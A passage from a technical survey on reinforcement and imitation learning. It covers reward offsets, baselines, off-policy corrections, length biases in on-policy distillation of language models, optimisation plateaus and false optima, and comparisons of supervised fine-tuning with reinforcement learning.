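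A constant offset c fits potential-based shaping if we set Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every non-terminal state, since then γΦ − Φ = c. The last step of a run is an exception because the potential afterwards is zero. The shaping reward for that step is c/(1 − γ), which is the usual c plus the discounted sum of the offsets that would have followed if the run had continued forever. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 100. An absorbing state that gives c at every step after the run ends adds the same discounted total.

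If Φ is the expert's value function, the shaped reward averages to the expert's advantage, the exact score from that lemma.

Shaping still affects how learning proceeds. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the potential added to its initial estimates of action values. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess, and a bad one can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

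### Noise in the sampled gradient

Adding a constant to the reward can worsen the gradient estimate the algorithm follows, even when it leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Take a one-step task with two actions: A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns 0. The learner has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A, and starts with even odds. The gradient of the sampled action's log-probability, log π, is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and each update multiplies this gradient by the reward.

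| | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update after sampling A | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Update after sampling B | 0 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Average update | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0 |

All three columns have the same average. But with c = 10 the standard deviation is 21 times as large as with no offset, so the learner needs 441 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

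The noise can also make the learner settle on the wrong action. Suppose c = 10 and each update changes the parameter by half the amount in the table. If the learner samples B first, the probability of B jumps from 50% to 92%, because a reward of 10 reinforces B even though A would have earned 11. In 44% of runs, the first three samples are all B, which leaves A with a probability of 4%. In roughly a third of those runs, A isn't sampled once in the next 1,000 tries. A large negative offset instead makes the learner less likely to repeat the action it has just tried.

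With c = −0.5, both samples raise the probability of A. A *baseline* is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to reduce noise in this way. A common choice is the average reward, here 0.5, but subtracting the average can also increase the noise. Once A has a probability of 0.9, the average reward is 0.9, and subtracting it gives updates of 0.01 after A and 0.81 after B. Their standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.03 without a baseline.

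The best constant is an average of the rewards, with each sample weighted by the squared size of its gradient. In this case it is 0.1, which removes the noise again. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) extends this formula to data from an older policy, where each sample is multiplied by an *importance weight*, the current policy's probability of the action divided by the older policy's. The best constant then depends on these weights too.

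### Offsets on recorded data

A baseline does no harm because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. Over somebody else's actions it generally doesn't. Suppose a recording contains each action a with frequency μ(a), and an algorithm weights the log probability of each recorded action by its reward plus c. It then maximises

Σₐ μ(a)·(r(a) + c)·log π(a) = Σₐ μ(a)·r(a)·log π(a) + c · Σₐ μ(a)·log π(a)

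The last sum is the cloning objective, so the offset sets how strongly the learner copies the data. If all the weights r(a) + c are zero or more, the whole expression is a cloning objective for reweighted data, and its maximum is at

π(a) ∝ μ(a)·(r(a) + c)

Suppose a bad action with reward 0 makes up 80% of the recording, and a good action with reward 1 makes up the other 20%.

| Offset c | Weight on the bad action | Weight on the good action | Learned probability of the good action |
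|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Very large | about 0.8c | about 0.2c | 0.20 |

With a very large offset, the reward hardly matters and the learner simply reproduces the recording.

With c = −0.5, the bad action has a weight of −0.4, so the objective grows without limit as the learner's probability of that action approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering that probability. An on-policy learner would soon stop sampling the action, and this effect would fade.

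Collecting fresh data after each round of training repairs much of the damage. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) describes each round as one step towards a reweighted version of the policy that generated the data. With c = 1, the good action has twice the weight of the bad one, so each completed round doubles its odds. If those odds start at 1 to 4, ten rounds raise the good action's probability to 99.6%. With c = 10, each round multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so the same progress takes 73 rounds. If the data never change, the policy stays at the first round's result.

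Importance weights correct exactly for old data, so adding a constant to the reward again has no effect on average. But the weights can become very large, so most algorithms cap them. The correction is then incomplete for every sample that reaches the cap, and *Off-Policy RL* points out that a positive constant makes the learner imitate those samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) caps the weights at 1 and finds that a negative constant restrains the learner when it gives a trajectory a much higher probability than the policy that generated the data did, while a positive constant makes the learned policy more deterministic.

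### Offsets as a deliberate pull towards the data

Some recent methods use this cloning effect on purpose. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) train without importance weights and score each answer by r − V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline. They prove that the policy improves as long as V is no higher than the average reward in the data.

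That limit matters because it determines what happens to actions missing from the data. In a policy with a separate score for each action, the gradient for a missing action's score is minus the action's probability times the total weight of the data, and this total weight equals the average reward minus V. Missing actions therefore lose probability when V is below the average reward and gain it when V is above, even though the data contain no information about them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that a baseline shift of 0.1 also worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, in off-policy settings that Arnal and colleagues had not covered.

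Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when the best policy is at least a stationary point of training on old data. They find that a plain reward generally requires importance weights for whole trajectories, and the variance of these weights tends to grow exponentially with trajectory length. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, β·log(π/π_ref), from the return and to choose exactly the right baseline.

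In the two-action task with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, let β = 1 and let the reference policy choose each action half the time. The best policy under the penalty chooses A with probability 0.73. The penalised reward is 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62 for A and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62 for B. With a baseline of 0.62, both actions have a weight of zero, so the update is zero however often each appears in the data. With any other baseline, the difference between 0.62 and the baseline multiplies a cloning term, and the policy moves.

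Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline slightly can still help. Without the shift, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the learner might choose. With it, the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, because the pull towards the data stops it from relying on actions it has rarely seen. The shift should shrink with the square root of the number of prompts. These results are theoretical and apply to tasks where the action determines the next state, as in writing text but not in driving.

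### When distilled language models write too much or too little

A language model controls the length of its answer because it stops by writing a special end token. On-policy distillation, where each token earns the log-ratio reward, can therefore distort length in the same ways. The type of distortion depends on how the algorithm combines these rewards within an answer.

Summing all later rewards favours short answers, because each further token is likely to add a negative reward until the student matches the teacher. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers commonly weight each token by its immediate reward alone because of this length bias and high variance.

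With immediate rewards, adding a constant c does not change the average gradient, even if answers vary in length, because c·∇log π averages to zero at each token separately. But the student is no longer penalised for disagreement with the teacher that occurs after it continues. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference this makes in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*. If the student stops with probability p, and C is the average disagreement still to come, the full gradient pushes the score of the end token up by p·C more than the immediate rewards do. With p = 0.3 and a future disagreement of 2 if the student continues, C is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the difference is 0.42. This difference disappears as the student approaches the teacher, which may explain why answers in some of their experiments first lengthened and later shortened.

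Averaging over the answer creates a different bias. If an algorithm gives every token the same score c and divides by the answer's length T, the average update is

E[ (c/T) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = c · ∇E[1/T]

A negative score therefore favours long answers and a positive score favours short ones, the opposite of what summing rewards does.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects in Qwen3 models. A wrong answer whose 100 tokens total −50 averages −0.5 per token, but adding 900 tokens of padding that score 0 raises the average to −0.05. In one pair of models, answers grew sharply while the average score rose and accuracy collapsed. In another pair, the student learned to write a safe opening that the teacher scored highly and then stop. The growing answers in the *GR-OPD* experiments, where every token in an answer received the same averaged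 score, fit the first pattern.

Wang and colleagues shrink extreme token scores, either by clipping them or by replacing each score x with log(1 + |x|) and keeping the sign of x. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.1% to 28.6% with clipping and 30.4% with the logarithm. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 26.7% to 28.1% with clipping and 26.8% with the logarithm. Both methods keep the division by length, yet answers were shorter with clipping, which suggests that extreme scores were part of the problem.

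Xie and colleagues keep the future rewards but average them, adding each token's own reward to the mean of those that follow. They report that this discourages both very short and very long answers. Their full method raised an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on one year of the AIME competition by 25.8 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. That method also puts a lower limit on the reward and uses each batch of answers several times, so the averaging may account for only part of the gain.

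### Repetition and mismatched end tokens

Answers can also get longer when the algorithm neither sums nor averages rewards. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) used immediate rewards with three teacher-student pairs. Training went well at first, but then, within about 30 steps, nearly all answers reached the length limit, 30% to 60% of them ended in heavy repetition, and accuracy fell. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average score was four to nine times that of other tokens.

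The reward can favour repetition. Suppose a sentence has already occurred several times, and the student gives another repetition a probability of 0.95 while the teacher gives it 0.99. Repeating the sentence earns log(0.99/0.95) = 0.04, and not repeating it earns log(0.01/0.05) = −1.6. The update makes the student more likely to repeat, although the teacher might never have started the loop. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing complete, good solutions into the training data and penalising the student for moving too far from a reference policy, and average accuracy rose by 7.2%.

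In other cases the student learns not to end its text because the two models use different end tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen3 using a teacher with a different end token. Whenever the student stopped, the teacher gave the student's end token a low probability, even if the teacher would have stopped at the same point. For instance, if the student gives its end token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.001, stopping earns a reward of about −6.7. The student could not discover the teacher's end token by sampling, since it gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. The student's probability of writing its own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero.

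Of the four corrections compared, letting either token end the answer made almost no difference, because the rewards stayed the same. The other three changed the probabilities used to compute the rewards, and all three kept answers close to the teacher's length. One added up the teacher's end-token probabilities and assigned the total to the student's token, another treated all end tokens as a single "stop" action for both models, and the third allowed the student only one end token. In the example, if the teacher gives its own end token a probability of 0.9, the reward for stopping rises from −6.7 to log(0.901/0.8) = 0.12.

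The single "stop" action also shortened answers in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The settings of the two Gemma models list the same two end tokens, but the models tend to end answers with different ones, so developers can detect the mismatch only by measuring the probability that each model gives to each token at the end of an answer. A mismatch is unlikely to have caused the padding that Wang and colleagues found, because both models in that pair come from the same family and had already been trained to answer questions.

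Longer answers don't always mean worse reasoning. Many of the overlong Qwen3 answers gave the correct result early and then repeated themselves. One of the graders that Yang and colleagues used searches only the last 300 characters for the answer, so it can mark such a solution wrong.

If the student learns only from the tokens it generates, the teacher's end token has no effect when the student never generates it. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) instead compares several likely tokens at each position and always includes the end tokens, even when they are not among the teacher's most probable tokens.

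Some teachers write much longer answers than the student has room for. The teacher in He, Lei and colleagues (2026), *SimpleOPD*, can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, while most of the students had a limit of 32,000 during training. Ignoring the rewards on end tokens helped at first, but the share of cut-off answers still rose sharply later in training. A penalty for moving away from the initial student brought that share close to zero.

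Correcting the end tokens wasn't always enough for Yang and colleagues either. The developers of the model K2-Horizon released checkpoints from several stages of its training. A student that started from the earliest checkpoint learned the teacher's end token without any correction, but late in its own training it stopped ending its answers. The same happened more gradually when both end tokens counted as one action. Yang and colleagues have not found the cause.

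## Which rewards leave gradient descent on a plateau or in a false optimum?

A reward can rank all policies correctly and still fail in training. Learning algorithms change a policy in small steps, so they make progress only if some small change to the current policy noticeably raises the reward.

We can picture the expected return as the height of a landscape, with one point for each setting of the policy's parameters. Training climbs this landscape (or descends, if the objective is a loss). A *plateau* is a level or nearly level region where the policy is poor. A *local optimum* is a point from which no small step leads up. A *false optimum* is either a local optimum where the policy does the task poorly, or a poor policy that scores highest under a badly chosen reward.

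A bad landscape and a wrong objective need different remedies. A better starting point or optimiser could help in a bad landscape, where the right policy has the highest score but training doesn't reach it. If the objective is wrong, a poor policy has the highest score, and a better optimiser only finds it sooner. Comparing the trained policy's score with that of a policy that does the task well distinguishes the two cases. The car that crashed to escape negative rewards was in a bad landscape, because staying on the centre line would have scored higher. The car that circled to collect a bonus before parking had a wrong objective.

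### A policy that is right once in a hundred tries

Suppose a policy chooses between a right action with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0. Its only parameter is z, the log-odds of the right action, which gives that action a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the simplest *softmax* policy, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities. The expected reward is p, and the log loss on the right action is −log p. Their slopes are

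dp/dz = p(1 − p)

d(−log p)/dz = −(1 − p)

When the right action has probability p = 0.01, the expected reward has a slope of 0.0099 per unit of difference between the two rewards, while the log loss has a slope of 0.99 in absolute value. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) attribute the extra factor of p in the first slope to the source of the data, because a learner that picks its own actions rarely tries the right one, whereas a recording always contains it.

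The table shows roughly how many steps of size 1 the policy needs to reach p = 0.5 with exact gradients.

| Starting probability | Expected reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10 |

The log loss is also *convex*, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, so any local minimum is as low as the loss can go. This holds for every linear softmax policy, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of features of the state. The expected reward is an S-shaped curve in z, nearly flat at both ends.

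With one state and two actions, this S-shape causes only a plateau. False optima can appear when several states share a parameter. Suppose a learner with one parameter θ meets two equally common states. In state A, the log-odds of turning right are θ, and right is correct. In state B, they are 10θ, and left is correct. The best value is θ = −0.37, which earns an average reward of 0.69. But if training starts at θ = 1, the learner turns right almost every time in B, so the slope of the reward there is close to zero. Training then follows the slope in A, which increases θ, and the average reward approaches 0.5 as the learner comes to turn right in both states. The log loss on the same two states has a single minimum at θ = −0.28, where the average reward is also 0.69.

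That comparison evaluates both objectives on the same states, but cloning normally uses the expert's states. In the lane example, the squared loss is b², which is also convex but does not depend on k, so gradient descent cannot learn k from it. Reward is harder to optimise than the cloning loss, but it is measured on the states the learned policy visits.

### More actions, longer plateaus

With three or more actions, gradient descent can favour a mediocre action over the best one for a long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The exact gradient changes each action's score by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. That average is 0.149 at the start, so the best action's score grows at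 a rate of 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 and the second-best action's at 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038. The policy soon chooses the second-best action most of the time. It then learns slowly, because the best action is rare and its reward is only 0.1 higher. Training took more than 7,000 iterations to escape this plateau.

The worst action helps create the trap by lowering the average reward, which makes the second-best action look good by comparison. Once the second-best action dominates, the best action gains on it only if the best is at least four times as probable as the worst.

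This is still a plateau, not a false optimum. Mei and Osband cite a proof that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually reaches the best policy. According to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), once the best action has the largest gradient, its gradient remains the largest and its probability keeps rising. But *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) describes a chain of states in which the best action's score falls until the policy has improved enough earlier in the chain.

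In a limited training run, a long plateau can look just like a local optimum. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) used a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They started from random policies and followed the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise, but about 25% of the runs still ended at the smaller reward. Around one such policy, the gradient was negligible and none of the random directions they tried improved the return.

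Sharing parameters between situations can also create plateaus. Schaul and colleagues study two situations with two actions each, where one shared parameter helps in one situation as much as it hurts in the other. Suppose the learner is right 5% of the time in situation A and 30% in B. Under the expected-reward gradient, its success rises at a rate of 0.078 in B but falls at 0.0055 in A. By the time it has learned B, it is even worse at A and has to cross a plateau to learn it. With log loss, success rises in both, at rates of 0.057 in A and 0.095 in B. In simulations with eight situations, learning curves went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. The plateaus largely disappeared when the researchers trained a separate network for each situation or chose actions at random instead of using the learner's policy.

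Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, show how plateaus and false optima can worsen as the number of actions, K, grows. They study one-step decisions, such as recommendations, learned from logs with importance weights. Like the expected reward, the resulting objectives are linear in the policy's probabilities. For some problems, gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of iterations proportional to K. A long plateau is unsurprising, since a policy that starts by choosing evenly among a million items gives the right one a probability of one in a million. The number of local maxima can also be exponential in K.

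Their alternative maximises the log probability of each logged action, weighted by its reward. This objective has no false optima for linear softmax policies. On three datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and one million actions, it worked with every batch size and learning-rate schedule they tried. Small changes in these settings could ruin training with importance-weighted objectives. Two of the importance-weighted methods, OffCEM and POTEC, would have the same best policy given unlimited data. POTEC, which learns only which cluster of items to choose from, consistently did better, so the difference must come from optimisation.

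The log objective achieves this by optimising for a different policy. Like other reward-weighted cloning, it biases the learned policy towards the data. Aouali and Sakhi reduce this effect by always taking the learned policy's most probable action. They give no guarantee for deep networks trained end to end.

### Rewards that are zero almost everywhere

*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2022) analyses an imitation reward that is 1 if the learner's state and action appear together in the expert's recording and 0 otherwise. The car that drives at a constant distance from the lane gets a reward of 0, because the recording contains u = 0 only at x = 0. This reward therefore avoids the false optimum that came from comparing actions by step number.

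Ciosek proves that a learner that maximises this reward does nearly as well as the expert on any task reward between 0 and 1 per step. The expert must always take the same action in a given state. With S states, it is enough (unless the permitted probability of failure is tiny) for the recording to have

N ≥ 800 · S · τ³ / η²

steps, where η is the permitted gap in reward per step and τ measures how long the expert takes to forget where it started. For 100 states, τ = 5 and η = 0.1, this is a billion steps, so the theorem is more useful as a proof that the objective is right than as a guide to how much data to collect. The guarantee can't extend to experts that randomise. If an expert turns left half the time and right half the time, both actions earn 1, and a learner that always turns left has a perfect score.

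The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, and this reward makes that hard. A learner that starts on the recorded path can learn it one step at a time. Away from the path, every action earns 0 until the learner rejoins it. If rejoining takes ten correct choices, each among four actions, a random policy succeeds about once in a million tries. In the lane, where steering is continuous, a policy that samples its steering from a normal distribution hits exactly u = 0 with probability zero. Every such policy has an expected reward of 0, so the gradient is zero everywhere.

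For his experiments with simulated robots, Ciosek therefore used a denser reward: 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair. For the car this is 1 − x² − u², which has a slope almost everywhere. It also changes the best policy, because the u² term penalises steering. On the road with g = 1, the best policy steers about −0.62x instead of the expert's −0.5x. The guarantee no longer applies, but on four robots the method was competitive with the best of the other imitation methods and did better than cloning. Training on one of these robots took 99 minutes, compared with 17 seconds for cloning.

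### Groups of answers that all score the same

A similar difficulty arises when a language model learns from problems with checkable answers. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each a reward, often 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to training. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the same happens whenever all the answers get the same reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't help.

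*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these *silent groups*. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the probability of a silent group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers per group, the chance that all receive the same reward, and so provide no gradient, is 0.8% when the probability of a correct answer is p = 0.5, but 92% when p = 0.01. The chance is also 92% at p = 0.99, but this matters less because the model already solves the problem almost every time.

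The exact gradient at p = 0.01 is not zero, but a small group usually contains no right answer and so gives no update. When a group does contain one, dividing by the standard deviation makes the update larger. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division amounts to optimising a different function of the success rate. In the two-action example, the slope for very large groups becomes √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.1 at p = 0.01, which is ten times the slope of the expected reward and a tenth of the slope of the log loss. With groups of eight, the average slope is only about 0.025, because most groups contain no right answer.

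*SCOPE-RL* (2026) proposes measuring, before training, the fraction of problems whose groups show any variation in reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to deal with silent groups, which show none. DAPO identifies silent groups and samples again, and GRESO predicts which problems will be uninformative and skips them. Skipping saves computation, but the model still doesn't learn to solve the problems it always gets wrong. RL-ZVP instead rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones even in silent groups, by amounts that depend on how uncertain the model was about each token.

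*EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct answer to groups where every answer is wrong and gives it a positive advantage. This pushes the model towards an answer it did not write, much as cloning does. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines the opposite, adding artificial zero-reward answers to groups where every answer is right. One added zero gives each of eight right answers an advantage of 0.33, and eight zeros raise this to 0.97. The larger advantages did not improve performance, which is unsurprising because the added zeros contain no information about which right answers are better.

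### Accurate rewards that barely vary

A reward that varies only slightly across a model's outputs can still cause a plateau. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation over the model's own outputs, whether the average reward is low or high. Optimisers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch don't solve the problem, because prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute much less than the others.

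Three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark contained many prompts for which nearly all of the model's outputs earned the same reward before fine-tuning. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its rewards were almost uniformly low. Across the benchmark, reinforcement learning did worse relative to cloning on datasets with more of these prompts.

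Large output spaces are also hard to explore, so they ran a test that ruled out poor exploration as the cause. They pretrained classifiers on images or sentences with several labels each, then changed the correct label for some examples to one the classifier had learned to avoid. There were few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that if σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, the time required grows at least as fast as 1/σ² for reinforcement learning but only as log(1/σ) for supervised learning. The two-action table shows the same pattern.

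The reward's scale and spacing therefore matter as well as its ranking of answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with seven rewards. One served as the ground truth, standing in for human preferences. Another ranked all answers exactly as the ground truth did but placed their scores closer together. The other five were reward models trained on different mixtures of answers. The researchers put all seven rewards on a common scale, and the table shows four of them.

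| Reward | Variance | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the ground-truth score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than the ground truth. After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth score correlated at 0.83 with a reward's variance and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers. These correlations exclude the ground truth and rest on only six rewards, one of them designed to separate accuracy from variance, so I would not expect the same numbers elsewhere.

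Rewards with low variance leave gradient descent on a plateau, and inaccurate rewards give it the wrong objective. With longer training, the inaccurate rewards stopped helping sooner than accurate ones and could lower the ground-truth score. Reward variance also depends on the policy, and in further experiments different language models did best with different reward models.

### The pendulum study

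A study from 2019 makes these faults visible in a problem with one parameter. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, simulated a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. If α is its angle from upright and the motor applies a torque of θα, each step costs

α² + w·(θα)²

where w sets the price of effort. They averaged the total cost over ten starting angles and plotted it against θ.

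The global optimum was at about θ = −0.1. In Hämäläinen and colleagues' equations, gravity tips a slightly tilted pendulum with a torque of about 0.098α, so this policy only just outweighs gravity. A false optimum lay near θ = 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. A slightly negative θ uses more effort but is still too weak to keep the pendulum up. Raising w made the difference between the two optima smaller relative to the region around them. With a large enough penalty on effort, hanging down would become the optimal policy, and the objective itself would be wrong, not just hard to optimise. They compare this to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground because moving is penalised too heavily.

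Longer runs made the false optima more pronounced, because a badly controlled pendulum had more time to build up cost far from the target. This suggests starting with short runs and lengthening them during training. When the optimised variables were a fixed list of torques instead of a policy, long runs turned the cost landscape into a narrow valley, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, because an early torque affects every later angle and a late one affects hardly any. Specifying target angles instead of torques greatly reduced this problem.

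They also replaced the costs with exponentiated rewards, e^(−α²) for the angle and a similar term for effort. These lie between 0 and 1, so one very bad step can't dominate the total, but they flatten out far from the target. At α = 3, the squared cost has a slope of 6, while the exponentiated reward has a slope of about 0.0007. In their tests on fixed lists of torques, optimisation was slower with exponentiated rewards.

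Ending each run once the pendulum had tipped more than 2 radians removed the false optimum at the bottom, since the pendulum could no longer hang there and collect rewards. But combining this rule with costs created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over to end the run and avoid further costs, as in the crashing car example. A weaker push would take longer to end the run, and a stronger one would incur a higher cost for effort. Adding a bonus for every step before the end (an *alive bonus*) removed this optimum, as did the exponentiated rewards, which are never negative.

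To test whether the results held on harder problems, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using a neural network with over two million parameters. Ending runs when any part other than the feet touched the ground again gave a smoother landscape with fewer local optima. But they could plot only two random directions out of two million, and they warn that such plots make a landscape look easier to optimise than it is.

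### Remedies and what they cost

Starting from a clone is the most direct way off a plateau. In the two-action example, log loss raises p from 0.0001 to 0.01 in about five steps, which saves about 9,900 steps of reinforcement learning. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues got an average training reward of 0.10 from reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when they cloned first. Cloning on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual steps, led to 96% of the reward that followed a full cloning phase. However, cloning requires somebody to supply good answers, and it helps only if it makes the right actions likely in the states where the learner needs them.

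An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. In the grid of Ahmed and colleagues, a bonus that shrank during training reduced the share of runs that ended at the smaller reward from about 25% to zero. The bonus created a path between the two solutions without a valley in the objective. However, a bonus that stays in place changes the best policy. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and a bonus weight of 0.1, the best policy picks the better action only 73% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues found that the benefit of more random policies depended on the task. On NarrativeQA there was no benefit, and the smallest bonus lowered the training reward from 0.10 to 0.08. Razin and colleagues explain that a language model has so many possible outputs that more randomness rarely leads to better answers. Higher learning rates and sampling temperatures didn't help either.

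Mei and Osband change the update rather than the reward. They give less weight to rare actions with negative advantages, because those actions make a mediocre one look good. This let the policy escape much faster in the three-action example. When states share parameters, the method can settle on a suboptimal policy, but in a test with a neural network it still recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient.

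Early termination removes false optima in states where the task has already failed, and saves simulation time. It requires an alive bonus or another safeguard against learning to end runs early. The learner also gets no practice in the states that would follow termination, so a humanoid whose runs end at every fall won't learn to stand up again.

A denser reward, such as Ciosek's distance reward, gives the learner a score it can improve from any state. However, the nearest recorded expert action may be wrong for the learner's state. Asking the expert what to do in that state avoids this problem, but requires an expert who can answer. Even then, the learner can get stuck in a bad policy if training treats the visited states as fixed.

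Even a score for every action may not remove the softmax plateau. Suppose the expert gives the right action a probability of 0.99 and the learner gives it p = 0.01. The slope of the reverse KL is p(1 − p) times the difference in log-odds, or 0.0099 × 9.2 = 0.09. The slope of the forward KL is 0.98, because it doesn't depend on the learner trying the right action. To use the forward KL, the learner needs the expert's probabilities for all the actions, or at least a sample of the expert's choices.

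## Does training on the learner's own states help in practice?

An experiment that measures the effect of training on the learner's own states has to change whose states are used and keep everything else the same. Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning rarely do this. They also change the feedback, because supervised fine-tuning gives the model a label for every token, while reinforcement learning often gives it one score per answer. The two methods also tend to use different data and learning rates, which set the size of each update. If the model trained with reinforcement learning does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

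### Card games and street directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods on tasks that changed after training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, with supervised learning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

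In one task, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions during training and with "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the pictures. The table gives scores in per cent.

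| Change after training | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Form of directions, streets given as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Form of directions, streets given as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

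Reinforcement learning raised the score in every row, and fine-tuning lowered it. The model could probably still work out which way to go after its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when the rule asks for "left" or "right" scores close to zero even if it has worked out the correct direction.

Training on the learner's own answers can't fully explain the gains. During reinforcement learning, a checking program commented on each answer, and the model could try again. With the same amount of computation, success on the changed card values rose by 5.99 percentage points when the model had up to ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.48 points when it had one, although it was learning from its own answers in both cases.

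In the card game with images, fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning even on the rule it trained on. Chu and colleagues checked whether a badly chosen learning rate could explain some of this damage. They did ten more runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the network were trained, but these did not close the gap. They suspect that the model fitted the many reasoning tokens and neglected the few that name the cards.

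Reinforcement learning also depended on the cloning that came before it. Without this initial fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers and the checker could extract no reward from them. When the fine-tuning went on too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance on the changed rule.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that take images as input and looks for the cause of the generalization gap in the training data. It proposes closing the gap by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, but the model would still learn from answers it did not generate.

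### Does on-policy training forget less?

Training on a new task can damage older abilities, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Chen, Razin and colleagues, makes a similar case for on-policy data.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a practical example. The company wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of the company's internal documents and still follow instructions. It first trained the model on documents, with or without ordinary chat answers mixed in, and then used on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Scores are percentages.

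| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
| After documents only | 43 | 45 |
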